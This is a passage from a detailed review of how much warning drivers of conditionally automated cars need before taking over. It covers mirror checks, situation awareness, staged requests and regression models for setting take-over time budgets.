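These times are longer than the averages in other experiments because they describe the slower drivers. At 8 s, nine in ten were driving, but some of them had probably not yet looked in a mirror. In *Transitioning to manual driving requires additional time after automation deactivation*, Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2018) conclude from the same experiment that drivers can switch the automation off fairly quickly but need longer to understand the traffic.

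However, the last row overstates how much the automation delayed the distracted drivers. They were at most 5 s slower to glance at a mirror than drivers who had been in control all along, so it took at least 7 to 10 s for 90% of the manual drivers to look. Much of the 12 to 15 s is therefore the ordinary interval between mirror checks. The difference matters because a driver who has been playing Tetris has no recent look to remember, unlike a manual driver who last checked 8 s ago.

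### Knowing where the other cars are

A glance at a mirror does not show how much the driver has understood. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness*, measured understanding directly by showing 34 people animated clips of traffic lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 s. The clips showed the view from the middle lane of a three-lane road, with working mirrors and four or six other cars. After each clip, viewers placed the cars from memory on a plan of the road and marked each one as slower than, faster than or as fast as their own.

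Longer clips helped with every part of the task, but only up to a point that depended on what the viewers had to remember:

| What viewers had to reproduce | Longer clips stopped helping after about |
|---|---|
| Which lane each car was in | 3 s |
| How many cars there were | 7 s |
| Where the cars were | 12 s |
| Which cars were faster or slower | Still improving at 20 s |

Speed takes longest to judge because people have to work it out from changes in a car's position, which they can track only after finding the car. Viewers' eye movements fit this explanation. Between about 2 and 4 s they divided their attention roughly equally between the road ahead and the mirrors, and from 7 s onwards they looked mostly at the road and glanced at the mirrors less often.

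The 20 s figure is partly due to the cars' similar speeds. The other cars differed from the viewer's car by at most 9 km/h, so the fastest gained at most 7.5 m on it in 3 s. A car approaching 30 km/h faster would gain 25 m in that time, and a driver would probably notice it much sooner.

Other features of the experiment make the times too short for a real take-over. The viewers were young and mostly from an engineering university. They knew that a memory test was coming, had no other task to put down and did not have to decide anything. On the other hand, a driver does not need to know every car's position. A distant car behind in the far lane hardly matters to someone who only has to brake.

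Viewers who felt that a clip had been long enough did not place the cars more accurately than those who felt rushed. If drivers are no better at judging how well they know the traffic around them, telling them to take over when they feel ready is a weak safeguard.

### Looking where a hidden hazard might be

Good drivers also look at places where something could appear, such as the front of a parked lorry that might hide a pedestrian. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) tested whether drivers understood the road by checking for this habit. Drivers did a task inside a simulated car for more than a minute, after being told not to look up. A tone then signalled them to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 s before the car reached a possible hazard, and an eye tracker recorded whether they looked towards it. Another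 group drove manually throughout.

The manual drivers detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who had 4 s of lead time. Drivers needed at least 8 s to anticipate hazards as well as the manual drivers. The experiment tested no lead times between 6 s and 8 s, so the threshold for these hazards could be anywhere in that range.

This test is closer to real driving than rebuilding a scene from memory, because it measures whether drivers look at the right place in time. It is a severe case, though, because drivers were not allowed to look up. Someone who glances at the road now and then while reading would start with some idea of the surroundings.

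Drivers may need more than 8 s of lead time when hazards are moving. Tan and Zhang (2022) draw this conclusion in *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers' situation awareness* from a simulator study by SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research. In that study, *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time*, drivers detected a smaller share of hazards when some of them were moving, and they noticed more with a longer lead time. In an earlier laboratory experiment, SWOV had found that even a short task briefly reduced people's awareness of hidden hazards after they had finished it.

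### Awareness before a motorway exit

Tan and Zhang tested how much drivers knew when they chose to take over for a motorway exit, which a car can announce well in advance. Thirty people joined from home by video call and played a number game on their phones while a simulated car drove. A voice then asked them to take over for an exit 6 to 60 s away, with twelve lead times in random order. When they pressed the space bar to take control, the picture froze and they answered twelve questions about two cars ahead and their own speed and turn signal.

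Drivers answered on average 57% to 69% of the questions correctly with leads of 6 to 14 s, and 67% to 84% with leads of 16 to 60 s, depending on the lead. After adjusting for trial order and for how close drivers were to the exit when they took over, Tan and Zhang found that awareness stopped improving at a lead somewhere between 16 and 30 s.

The exact threshold is uncertain because the study paired each lead time with a particular kind of exit. Scores were lower with 8 s than with 6 s, and higher with 16 s than with any longer lead, a pattern that time alone is unlikely to explain. Some of the traffic scenes were probably easier. The analysis also excluded drivers who missed the exit, as a third did with the 8 s lead.

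The general increase is still credible, and there are good reasons why it continued for longer than in the experiment with video clips. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers’ Situation Awareness*, Tan and Zhang note that their drivers had to leave a game, work out what the other cars were going to do and decide when to act. In the video experiment, Lu and colleagues asked only for the layout and speeds of the traffic.

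Drivers pressed the space bar to take over 0.41 s later for each additional second of lead time, almost the same rate as in *Take over!*, where the obstacle was real and close. With 60 s of notice, the average driver took over after 27 s, but some took over much earlier, before they knew enough about the traffic.

### Steady steering

Steering takes longest to return to normal. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of 37 experienced drivers aged 28 to 67, who used the University of Leeds simulator on a three-lane motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for at least 10 s. The driver then steered for a minute before the car took over again. The researchers examined the first of these minutes in 5 s steps.

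Drivers needed about 35 to 40 s to reach a stable position in the lane, whether the automation switched off at a fixed time or because they had looked away. From about 10 s after the switch-off, they steered more steadily if it had come at a fixed time. Their gaze was also steadier. When the automation switched off because they had looked away, the share of time they spent looking at the centre of the road fluctuated for most of the following minute. They also slowed down more, to a minimum of 26.5 m/s (95 km/h) on average, compared with 29.5 m/s (106 km/h) after the fixed interval.

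Merat and colleagues attribute the difference to predictability, since drivers steered better when they could expect the handover. But in the other drive, the car was designed to hand over control only to people who had just been looking away, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of surprise from that of distraction.

The study also did not include a drive that was manual from start to finish. A driver's lane position always varies a little, so 35 to 40 s is the time until the weaving settled down, not necessarily the time until it matched that of someone who had driven manually throughout. This time was measured from when the automation switched off, not from a warning beforehand.

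Part of the recovery may require driving, because drivers relearn how the car responds by steering it. A longer lead time gives them more time to look around but may not shorten this final stage, so these results do not mean that a car should give 40 s of notice.

### How more time to look could improve the manoeuvre

The measured times suggest why drivers can benefit from a longer lead even though they respond later. They have to look before they can choose a manoeuvre, so a driver whom the obstacle forces to act early acts on a partial picture:

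time to look before acting = take-over time − time of the first look at the road

By this measure, drivers in *Take over!* had about 1.4 s to look with a 5 s budget and about 2 s with a 7 s budget.

Between 1 and 3 s, viewers in the experiment by Lu and colleagues were still learning which lane each car was in, so the drivers with 5 s probably began to act before they knew this reliably. An extra 0.6 s would help them learn the lanes, but it would not be nearly enough to judge the speed of a car coming up from behind.

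The timing of mirror checks is consistent with this. Lu and colleagues report that drivers in *Take over!* first checked a mirror at about 3 s on average, later than the average first input with either time budget. That average presumably covers only drivers who used a mirror, and most of them skipped the shoulder check.

How much an incomplete understanding of the road matters depends on the manoeuvre. A driver who brakes for an obstacle mainly needs to see the obstacle, although a car close behind makes hard braking risky. A driver who changes lanes needs to know whether the next lane is free and whether anyone is about to enter it. Extra time to look should therefore help most when the driver has to change lanes in traffic.

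The explanation combines results from separate experiments. Samuel and colleagues varied the lead time and found that drivers with more time looked for hazards better. Lu and colleagues, and Tan and Zhang, measured what drivers knew about the traffic but did not have them drive afterwards. Merat and colleagues measured steering but did not vary the lead time. A direct test would vary the lead time, record what each driver looked at before the first input, and check whether drivers who looked more also changed lanes more safely.

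### Drivers who have time and do not look

There is some evidence that drivers with plenty of time do not use it to look around, which would undermine the explanation. For the British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), researchers tested 97 people in simulators in London and Loughborough. The participants spent two to four minutes in automated motorway driving, most of them with a task such as a phone game, a magazine or a drink. A beep and a display then prompted them to take over within 30 s.

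The drivers took over after about 3 to 5 s on average, depending on the task, although one driver took 24.4 s. From the take-over request until the end of the 30 s of manual driving that followed, they spent more than 21 s looking at the road and about 0.6 s looking at the two mirrors combined. Five drivers never looked at a mirror in any of their drives.

More time does not guarantee more looking. But the researchers had told drivers to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so", which encourages a quick response. The situations also gave drivers little reason to use the mirrors, because they could slow down for roadworks or speed up as congestion cleared without changing lanes. Drivers looked in the mirrors more when they took over in congestion with no other task, which suggests that they adjust their checks to the traffic to some extent.

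A second problem for the explanation is that drivers who only partly understand the traffic situation do not always drive worse. Kuehn and colleagues found that drivers who had used the automation braked for a critical event as promptly as manual drivers and kept at least as much distance from the vehicle ahead. Collisions and critical situations were about equally common in both groups. Heavily distracted drivers also drove somewhat more slowly after taking over, which may have made up for what they had not yet seen. These results fit the idea that braking requires less knowledge of the traffic than changing lanes, but the automation also protected these drivers because it could brake at full strength until they switched it off.

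Whether the extra seconds are useful may depend on what the car tells the driver. According to White, Large and colleagues, in *Rebuilding Drivers’ Situation Awareness During Take-Over Requests in Level 3 Automated Cars*, proposed requests typically tell the driver to take control without trying to rebuild their awareness of the road. Drivers in the British study looked at the car's display for about a third of a second on average, apparently in search of information, but it told them only to take control. The Department for Transport report recommends that the display explain the reason for the request. For example, a driver who learns that the left lane closes in 400 m knows which mirror to check first.

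## Whether leads of ten seconds to a minute help further

A car that knows from its map where the automated stretch ends could announce the take-over a minute ahead. Most experiments gave drivers 8 s or less, so only a few studies show what longer notice adds. The argument that it helps has three steps:

1. Drivers with more notice respond later, but by less than the time added, so the take-over buffer grows.
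2. A larger buffer lets them look around before they choose a manoeuvre.
3. Drivers who have looked around collide less often and brake and steer less harshly.

A longer lead might not help, because drivers could spend all the extra time on their phones or look up before the obstacle is in sight.

### How much of the extra time drivers keep

Wan and Wu (2018), in *The Effects of Lead Time of Take-Over Request and Nondriving Tasks*, tested leads of 3, 6, 10, 15, 30 and 60 s. According to Du and colleagues, the drivers' other tasks ranged from typing and reading to taking a nap. Liang and colleagues estimate from the published graphs that average take-over times were between about 2 and 3 s. Even a minute's notice therefore delayed the average response by no more than about a second, so nearly all the extra time remained after drivers had taken over.

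A 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues also summarise, gives exact averages for a car travelling at 60 km/h. The buffer and the distance follow from them:

| Lead | Take-over time | Take-over buffer | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s | 16 m |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s | 67 m |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s | 126 m |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s | 199 m |

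Drivers responded 0.9 s later with a lead of 7 s than with 3 s and another 0.5 s later with 11 s, but slightly sooner with 15 s than with 11 s. Their responses were 1.0 s later with the longest lead than with the shortest, compared with the 3.2 s predicted by McDonald and colleagues' estimate of 0.27 s per extra second of lead. Shahini and colleagues found a similar flattening, with drivers taking only 0.15 s longer to respond with a lead of 10 s than with 8 s.

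Motorway exits are different because nothing forces drivers to respond early. In Tan and Zhang's web-based experiment, drivers responded about 0.4 s later for each extra second of lead time, which left them about 0.6 s more to spare, even with a lead of a minute. But drivers varied much more with longer leads, as the standard deviation of the take-over time grew from 1.4 s with a 6 s lead to 23 s with a 60 s lead.

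Other exit experiments that Tan and Zhang reviewed found much faster responses, averaging 2 to 4 s with 15 s of notice, 4.2 s with 18 s and 5.1 s with 30 s. In some of them, drivers had to change lanes to reach the exit, which probably made the take-over feel more urgent than in the web-based experiment, where the car was already in the exit lane.

The average buffer therefore grows with the lead in all these experiments. This is the best-supported step of the argument, but it gives little information about drivers who wait until the last moment.

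### A longer lead in a real car

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, followed drivers from the request through to the manoeuvre. They used a Volvo XC90 on a test track near Gothenburg. A second driver drove the car from the back seat with a hidden wheel and pedals, while the person in front had the impression that it was driving itself.

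The analysis covers 48 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. They followed a robot-controlled car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h, until it swerved aside and revealed a stationary balloon car about 3 s ahead. Sixteen drivers had received a take-over request 18 s before the balloon car, and 17 had received it 9 s before. The other 15 used adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and following distance but not steering, and got no request.

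Drivers put a hand on the wheel after 2.7 s on average with either lead. They switched the automation off after 4.4 s with the late request and 5.0 s with the early one, a difference that could be due to chance. They then had 4.6 s left before the obstacle with the late request and 13.0 s with the early one, so about 8.4 of the 9 extra seconds remained after they switched the automation off.

Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the small delay to the design of their system. Drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel to switch the automation off, and the request came before any danger was in view, so they were responding to the request itself. In most simulator experiments, drivers can switch the automation off by steering or braking, so they can wait until the obstacle looks close.

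The longer lead also let more drivers see the obstacle early. The balloon car was briefly visible from a crest in the road, between about 11 and 8 s away, before the vehicle ahead hid it again. Drivers with the early request first looked at the road, on average, 15 s from the obstacle, and those with the late request 5.6 s from it, when it was already hidden. Afterwards, 12 of the 16 drivers with the early request said they had seen the obstacle before the vehicle ahead swerved, compared with 6 of the 17 with the late request.

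This is good evidence that more notice can help drivers see a hazard in time, but the result depends on the hill. On a flat road, the vehicle ahead would probably have hidden the balloon car from both groups, and the extra 9 s would have given drivers time to settle at the wheel but no warning of the hazard.

Nobody crashed, but the early request made the manoeuvre gentler:

| Average | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s | Cruise control, no request |
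|---|---|---|---|
| Started steering before reaching the obstacle | 2.5 s | 3.2 s | 2.8 s |
| Steering response after the vehicle ahead swerved | 0.75 s | 0.65 s | 0.47 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² |

The two groups with a request reacted to the swerve almost equally fast, so most of the 0.7 s advantage came from having more time available when the obstacle appeared. The first two rows add up to 3.85 s for the early request and 3.25 s for the late one.

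Pipkorn and colleagues think that drivers with the early request had already braked as a precaution. Their speed records support this, since only that group slowed down on average. According to the braking counts in the results section, however, nine of the ten drivers who braked after a late request did so before the swerve. That contradicts the abstract and the discussion, so the labels of the two groups are probably swapped in those counts.

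The clearest examples of why extra seconds can matter are three drivers in the early-request group who needed 10 s or more to switch the automation off. Two failed at the first attempt because they pressed the buttons too briefly or missed them. The third had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. Pipkorn and colleagues think these drivers would probably have reacted too late or even crashed with a 9 s lead.

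The test track had no other traffic, and two experimenters sat in the back, so drivers may have been more alert than usual. Pipkorn and colleagues' study also differed from *Take over!* in both giving longer leads and sending the request before the obstacle appeared, so it cannot fully separate the effects of these two changes. With the late request, peak accelerations were only about 1.2 times those with cruise control, a much smaller difference than Gold and colleagues found between automated and manual driving.

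### Fifty seconds of notice without an obstacle

*Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, by Pampel, Large and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, compared leads of 5 and 50 s. In a simulator, 16 drivers rode in a car that followed a slow traffic jam on a motorway at 40 mph (64 km/h). In half the drives, the drivers played Tetris on a tablet. The traffic cleared just before the automation switched off.

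Drivers in this study could not take over early, even if they felt ready, so everyone had the full 5 or 50 s before driving. This isolates the effect of the time itself, whereas in most studies of long leads, drivers given a minute's notice may use only a few seconds of it.

During the first minute of manual driving, the average speed was 103 km/h after the long notice and 98 km/h after the short one (p = 0.004), though the gap narrowed towards the end. Pampel and colleagues interpret the faster return to motorway speed as a sign of better situation awareness. This interpretation is generous, because drivers who accelerate sooner may have noticed that the road was clear or may just have had a foot ready on the pedal. They are also not necessarily safer.

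Other measures gave little evidence that the long notice improved awareness. Neither eye movements nor lane keeping over the whole minute differed significantly between the two leads. Drivers weaved more in the first seconds when they had not been playing Tetris. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game kept them more alert, or that without it they had tried to regain control by turning the wheel while the automation was still on.

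The study had no hazard, so it cannot show whether 50 s prevents collisions. Taken together, the experiments support the three steps of the argument unevenly:

| Study | Leads | Larger buffer | Drivers see or know more | Safer or gentler driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and Wu | 3–60 s | Yes | – | Yes, with little gain beyond about 10 s |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | 3–15 s | Yes | – | Recommended 15 s |
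| Pipkorn and colleagues | 9, 18 s | Yes | Yes, because of the crest | Earlier, gentler steering, no crashes with either lead |
| Pampel and colleagues | 5, 50 s | Fixed by the design | No clear change in gaze | Faster return to motorway speed, lane keeping similar |
| Tan and Zhang | 6–60 s | Yes | Yes, up to 16–30 s | Not measured |

Only the test-track experiment covers all three steps with the same drivers, and it compared just two lead times. The drivers' reports of having seen the obstacle also came after the event, when they knew what to look for.

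### The case against very long leads

The main objection is that the benefit levels off. According to Liang and colleagues, Wan and Wu found steadier driving and fewer accidents with longer leads, but no significant further gain once the lead was very long. Wan and Wu wanted a lead that was efficient as well as safe, and considered 10 s acceptable.

Liang and colleagues list nine experiments that compared several leads. In six of them, the recommended lead, which ranged from 7 to 15 s, was the longest one tested. Wu and colleagues, for example, recommended 15 s but tested nothing longer, so their result cannot show where the benefit ends. Wan and Wu tested leads up to six times as long as the one they recommended, which makes their result stronger evidence of a limit to the benefit than most recommendations in the literature.

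The ceiling also depends on the measure, since the awareness scores in Tan and Zhang's experiment kept improving beyond 10 s.

A second worry is that drivers will treat an early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues attribute this warning to Huang and Pitts, who tested leads of up to 7 s, so it is a conjecture about longer leads. Tan and Zhang's results only partly support it. Drivers rated a 60 s lead as early, at 2.9 on a scale from 1 (extremely early) to 9 (extremely late), and considered 12 to 18 s about right. But their trust in the system rose from 4.0 out of 9 with a 6 s lead to 6.4 with a 60 s lead.

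Drivers may also go back to what they were doing. *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* (2023) reports that some drivers switched back and forth between the other task and the road after a request to leave the motorway, and identifies eight strategies for dividing attention and taking over. On the Volvo test track, drivers given the early request took longer to start watching the road without interruption (9.3 s, compared with 5.7 s for the late request), but they did so 8.7 s before the obstacle rather than 3.3 s. Looking away again therefore need not be harmful if enough time remains afterwards.

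Drivers given longer notice can find it harder to judge how much time they have. Tan and Zhang asked drivers to mark on a line how far they were from the exit. The average error was 42 m with a 6 s lead, 138 m with 30 s and 306 m with 60 s. At 60 mph (97 km/h), 306 m is about 11 s of driving. Part of the increase comes from the method. The line represented a longer distance when the lead was longer, so the same slip of the hand produced a larger error. As a share of the total distance, the error was smaller with 60 s than with 6 s.

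About 10% (three drivers) missed the exit with leads of 45 and 60 s, and 3% (one driver) missed it with a lead of 10 s. The difference means little with so few drivers, but the misses show that a longer lead does not help someone who postpones the take-over indefinitely.

The last problem arises when the car gives up control as soon as the driver responds. On the test track, drivers who got the early request were driving manually about 13 s before they reached the obstacle, and could see no reason for the request. Pipkorn and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that drivers look at the instrument panel more often in the seconds after a request. If nothing on the road needs the driver's attention, the driver may be looking down when the hazard appears.

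A car that keeps driving until the lead runs out would avoid this, as in the Nottingham experiment. But with a 50 s lead, a driver who is ready after 10 s and wants to change lanes would have to wait another 40 s. As a compromise, the car could let drivers take over whenever they choose and keep driving for those who need longer.

### Requests in stages

Breaking a long lead into stages is one way to address several of these objections. The car first informs the driver that the automated stretch is about to end, then warns, and finally commands the driver to take over. Drivers can finish a text message during the first stage, and the later stages indicate that time is running out.

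*When there is no rush to take over* (2026) describes a simulator test that compared single-stage and three-stage take-over requests with 32 drivers leaving a motorway. The three stages were information, warning and command, given through speech, moving graphics or both. With the three-stage requests, drivers looked at the road sooner, took over sooner and spent less time preparing than with the single-stage ones. They were also better prepared mentally, trusted the system more and reported less mental effort.

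The better preparation matters more here than the faster response, because responding faster is not a benefit in itself when there is no hurry. The effect was strongest for women and for drivers who waited for the command before responding. *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* also describes 32 drivers leaving a motorway in a simulator, so the two publications probably report the same experiment. That paper found that stages made drivers less likely to alternate between their task and the road.

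Hasegawa, Wu and Kihara (2024), in *Two-stage transition procedure reduces potential hazards on planned transitions in automated driving*, found that drivers changed lanes better after a two-stage transition. Their eyes first moved busily over a wide area, then settled on the centre of the road about 20 to 30 s after the preparation began. This timing fits Tan and Zhang's estimate of when awareness stops improving, and gives a reason to start the first stage well before the last 10 s.

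Warning drivers in stages can also fail. Epple, Roche and Brandenburg (2018), in *The Sooner the Better*, tested a warning followed by an alarm, with drivers free to take over between the two. Many waited for the alarm, which led to more crashes. Epple and colleagues recommend an earlier alarm or additional stages.

The two results are compatible if the last stage leaves enough time by itself. A driver who ignores everything before the command has a lead equal to the time from the command to the end of the automated stretch. If that is 5 s, the lead is 5 s, even if the car announced the take-over a minute earlier. The findings on leads of 4 to 8 s therefore still apply to the final stage of a staged request, and the earlier stages help only drivers who act on them.

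Some drivers take over late even with a long lead. In an exit experiment covered in Tan and Zhang's review, Wörle and colleagues signalled drivers 60, 15, 11 and 7 s before the exit, and the car made an emergency stop if the driver still did nothing. Take-over times ranged from 3.3 to 50.4 s and averaged 18.8 s. If they were timed from the first signal, the average driver took over 41 s before the exit and the slowest less than 10 s before it.

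### The inverted-U curve

Liang and colleagues combine the arguments for and against longer leads in a single curve. The outcome is poor when the lead is shorter than the time the driver needs to take over. It improves as the lead grows beyond that time, peaks, and then gradually declines. The best lead varies with the driver and the situation, because people who need longer to respond also seem to need a larger buffer afterwards.

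The curve proposed by Liang and colleagues is qualitative, with no fitted equation and no specific lead time for the peak. Its rising side has good support, including the failures with 2 s of lead time at Stanford and the larger buffers found by Wan and Wu. The falling side has much less support. Liang and colleagues say that safety and driving quality stay high after the peak. The curve declines because the outcome also includes drivers' comfort and the efficiency of the take-over.

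The curve therefore does not show that a 30 s lead is more dangerous than a 10 s one. There is also little evidence that drivers dislike long leads. Liang and colleagues support the flattening and the decline with two studies, one by Huang and Pitts and one by Gold and colleagues, but neither tested leads above 7 s. In Tan and Zhang's experiment, drivers felt readier with 60 s than with any shorter lead, and their acceptance of the system levelled off but did not fall. Liang and colleagues also mention a 2020 study by Yin and Pan in which older people preferred 45 s to 15 s.

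Some measures, such as drivers' sense of the distance left, get worse with a very long lead. A long wait may also encourage complacency over months of use, which no single-session experiment can detect. These effects are separate, and a combined score may not show which one caused a decline.

To find the best lead time, Liang and colleagues propose simulator experiments with leads from very short to excessively long, scored on a combination of driving data and drivers' ratings. The answer would depend on how these measures are weighted. Suppose a 10 s lead scores 90 out of 100 for safety and 80 for comfort, and a 30 s lead scores 95 and 60. With equal weights, the 10 s lead scores higher, at 85 to 77.5. If safety counts for 90% of the total, the 30 s lead scores higher, at 91.5 to 89.

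## How a time budget can be calculated

The best lead time depends on the driver, the traffic and the speed, so several research teams have tried to calculate it instead of using one fixed number. Some predict how well an average driver would perform with a given budget. A more cautious method bases the budget on the slowest drivers. Others propose that the car calculate a new budget for each take-over from what it can observe about the driver and the road.

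### Predicting the average take-over

Gold pooled six simulator experiments, including the comparison of 5 and 7 s in *Take over!*. They contained 753 take-overs by 203 drivers. Gold then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes to an outcome, to predict take-over time in seconds:

take-over time = 1.826 + 0.378 × budget − 0.168 × (lane − 2.030)² − 0.005 × (traffic − 15.801)² − 0.630 × ln(repetition) + 0.000209 × (age − 47.616)²

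Lane is 1 for the right lane, 2 for the middle and 3 for the left. Traffic is the number of vehicles per kilometre. Repetition is 1 for a driver's first take-over, 2 for the second, and so on.

Each extra second of time budget delays the response by 0.38 s. Drivers respond faster with practice, by 0.44 s on the second take-over and 1.45 s on the tenth, compared with the first. Traffic slows them most at about 16 vehicles per kilometre. Gold suggests that a lane change takes the most thought at this density because it is unclear whether one is possible.

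For a 30-year-old in the right lane of an empty motorway, taking over for the first time with a 5 s budget, the terms add up like this:

1.826 + 1.890 − 0.178 − 1.248 − 0 + 0.065 ≈ 2.4 s

The table gives the results for the same driver with a 7 s time budget and in traffic. The last two rows come from Gold's separate equations for acceleration.

| Predicted average | 5 s, empty road | 7 s, empty road | 5 s, 20 vehicles/km | 7 s, 20 vehicles/km |
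|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-over time | 2.4 s | 3.1 s | 3.5 s | 4.3 s |
| Take-over buffer | 2.6 s | 3.9 s | 1.5 s | 2.7 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 3.0 m/s² | 2.6 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² | 3.8 m/s² |
| Peak braking | 7.8 m/s² | 5.1 m/s² | 9.1 m/s² | 6.4 m/s² |

A driver in traffic with 7 s has about the same buffer as a driver on an empty road with 5 s, so traffic cancels the benefit of the extra 2 s. To give the driver in traffic a buffer of 3.9 s, the car would have to allow 8.9 s. Adding the 1.2 s delay that traffic causes to the 7 s budget would not be enough, because drivers also respond later when the budget is longer.

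Similarly, in Gold's first fit, each extra second of budget raised the minimum time to collision by 0.543 s, so the step from 5 to 7 s adds 1.09 s. The buffer grows by more over the same step, 1.24 s, so, as in the Michigan experiment, the gain is not evidence that drivers steered or braked more skilfully with more time. The traffic term is 0.002 × (traffic − 25.882)², which means that 20 vehicles per kilometre shorten the minimum by roughly 1.3 s compared with an empty road.

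A crash either happens or doesn't, so its model has to produce a probability. The standard form is:

probability of a crash = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z is a weighted sum of factors such as budget and traffic. An extra second of budget lowers z by a fixed amount, but the effect on the crash probability depends on the starting value of z. Lowering z from 0 to −1 reduces the probability from 50% to 27%, while lowering it from −4 to −5 reduces the probability from 1.8% to 0.7%. Extra time therefore prevents the most crashes in situations that are already dangerous.

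### How far to trust the equations

In *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, Gold, Happee and Bengler (2017) tested models built from the 753 take-overs on 729 more from five other simulator experiments, most of them run by unrelated researchers. The models predicted take-over time, minimum time to collision and crash probability accurately, and braking moderately well. Time budget, traffic density and repetition had the strongest influence. The non-driving task, the lane and the driver's age explained little.

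These predictions are much better for groups than for individuals. The equation for take-over time explains about 35% of the variation between take-overs, and its typical error is 0.87 s. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences between drivers. Braking is even harder to predict, because in moderately difficult situations some drivers braked fully and others not at all. The predicted 5.1 m/s² is an average of the two, and few drivers braked at close to that rate.

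The data also make it difficult to separate the effect of the budget from that of practice. The longest budget was 7.78 s instead of the intended 7 s, because the simulator showed drivers a speed of 120 km/h but moved the car at 107 km/h. All take-overs with that budget came from an experiment in which drivers had already completed at least eight earlier take-overs. Gold warns that the equation may overstate both effects. Applying it to budgets of 10 s or more extrapolates well beyond the data.

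### Planning for slow drivers

A few very long take-over times skew the distribution, and Liang and colleagues warn that budgets based on the mean give slower drivers too little time.

The steering times in *Take over!* illustrate the problem. Drivers with 7 s first steered after 3.65 s on average, with a standard deviation of 1.33 s. A lognormal curve is a common choice for skewed times. It assumes that the logarithms of the times follow the usual bell curve. The two published figures then fix its shape:

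σ² = ln(1 + (1.33 / 3.65)²) = 0.125, so σ = 0.353

μ = ln(3.65) − σ² / 2 = 1.232

The logarithm of 7 is 1.946, which is (1.946 − 1.232) / 0.353 = 2.02 standard deviations above μ. About 2% of drivers would therefore steer only after the budget had run out. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give 0.6%.

Drivers also need time to finish the manoeuvre. If a lane change takes 2 s, a driver with a 7 s budget has to start steering within 5 s, and on the same curve about 14% would start too late. Covering 95% of drivers would require a budget of 8.1 s, which is the 6.1 s by which 95% have started steering plus 2 s for the lane change. Covering 99% would require a budget of 9.8 s.

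Only 13 drivers had the 7 s budget, and their times may not follow a lognormal distribution. With so few drivers, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between about 1.0 and 2.2 s, which would put the share steering after 7 s between 0.4% and 7%. Most of these drivers also braked, so a late steering movement does not always mean a late response.

A more serious problem is that drivers adjust to the time they have. The slowest drivers in the group with a 7 s budget include people who could have acted earlier but saw no need to. For the group with a 5 s budget, the same calculation gives only about 0.2% steering after 5 s. Taken literally, this would mean the shorter budget is safer. A percentile is therefore useful only if it comes from drivers who had a reason to hurry, and measuring how the slowest 1% behave would take hundreds of them.

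### When a budget based on averages fails

Researchers at the University of Duisburg-Essen have tested time budgets only slightly longer than the average take-over time. Tanshi and Söffker began this work in *Determination of Takeover Time Budget Based on Analysis of Driver Behavior* (2022), giving 70 drivers aged 19 to 41 a budget of 7 s in eight situations. They judged 7 s suitable at 80 to 130 km/h with up to two other road users and three junctions, as long as drivers had their hands free, but too long for simpler situations.

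A follow-up, *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*, divided 83 young drivers into three groups. One group always had 7 s to take over. For the other two, each budget was an average take-over time from the earlier experiment, rounded to the nearest second, plus 1 or 2 s for the manoeuvre. This gave 5 or 6 s for the first take-over and 4 s for later ones. One of these two groups also saw a picture showing where the hazard was.

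Each driver met a stationary car on a motorway at 130 km/h, a motorway exit at 50 km/h, and a right turn at a country crossroads at 80 km/h, where a cyclist and a pedestrian were in the way. Nobody with a time budget of 7 s crashed, and fewer than 5% of that group failed to make the right turn. The groups with shorter budgets had nine crashes, and more than 60% of their drivers could not make the turn.

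Five of the nine crashes happened to drivers without the picture who met the stationary car on their first drive, with a budget of 6 s. About nine drivers were in this group, so roughly half crashed. Drivers who met the same car on a later drive had only 4 s, but just two of them crashed. Practice seems to have made up for the shorter budget, which agrees with the strong effect of repetition in Gold's equations.

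### Adding up the demands of the situation

Tanshi and Söffker then turned their results into a formula that a car could use before each take-over:

budget = response time + experience + 1.9 × road users + 0.2 × junctions + speed term + task term − practice term

The response time is 0.2 to 0.3 s. Experience takes 1 s for people who drive a lot and 2 s for those who drive little. The speed term rises from 0.25 to 1 s as the difference in speed between the car and the hazard grows. A handheld task adds 2.73 s, and any take-over after the first needs 0.4 s less. For a fairly experienced driver at 130 km/h, with a stationary car ahead and another vehicle nearby, the formula gives:

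0.2 + 1.5 + 1.9 × 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 0 = 6.5 s

The formula makes it clear why a particular budget is long or short, but its numbers have a weak basis. Tanshi and Söffker calculated the 1.9 s per road user by assuming that 7 s was right for the slowest driver in the motorway scene, so the formula necessarily gives 7 s for that case. Their experiment tested no budget longer than 7 s, so it cannot show that 7 s was enough.

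The practice term is also questionable. It is the product of 7 s and 0.053, a statistic for the share of variation that practice explained. A share of variation is not a share of time, so the product has no clear meaning.

The formula also gives strange results outside the scenarios it was derived from. For a repeated motorway exit at 50 km/h, it gives 1.75 s, yet three of nine attentive drivers in a Stanford study failed with 2 s. Ten nearby cars alone would add 19 s. Tanshi and Söffker acknowledge that the formula ignores where other road users are, and that their drivers were young and mostly alert.

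### Adding a buffer to a predicted take-over time

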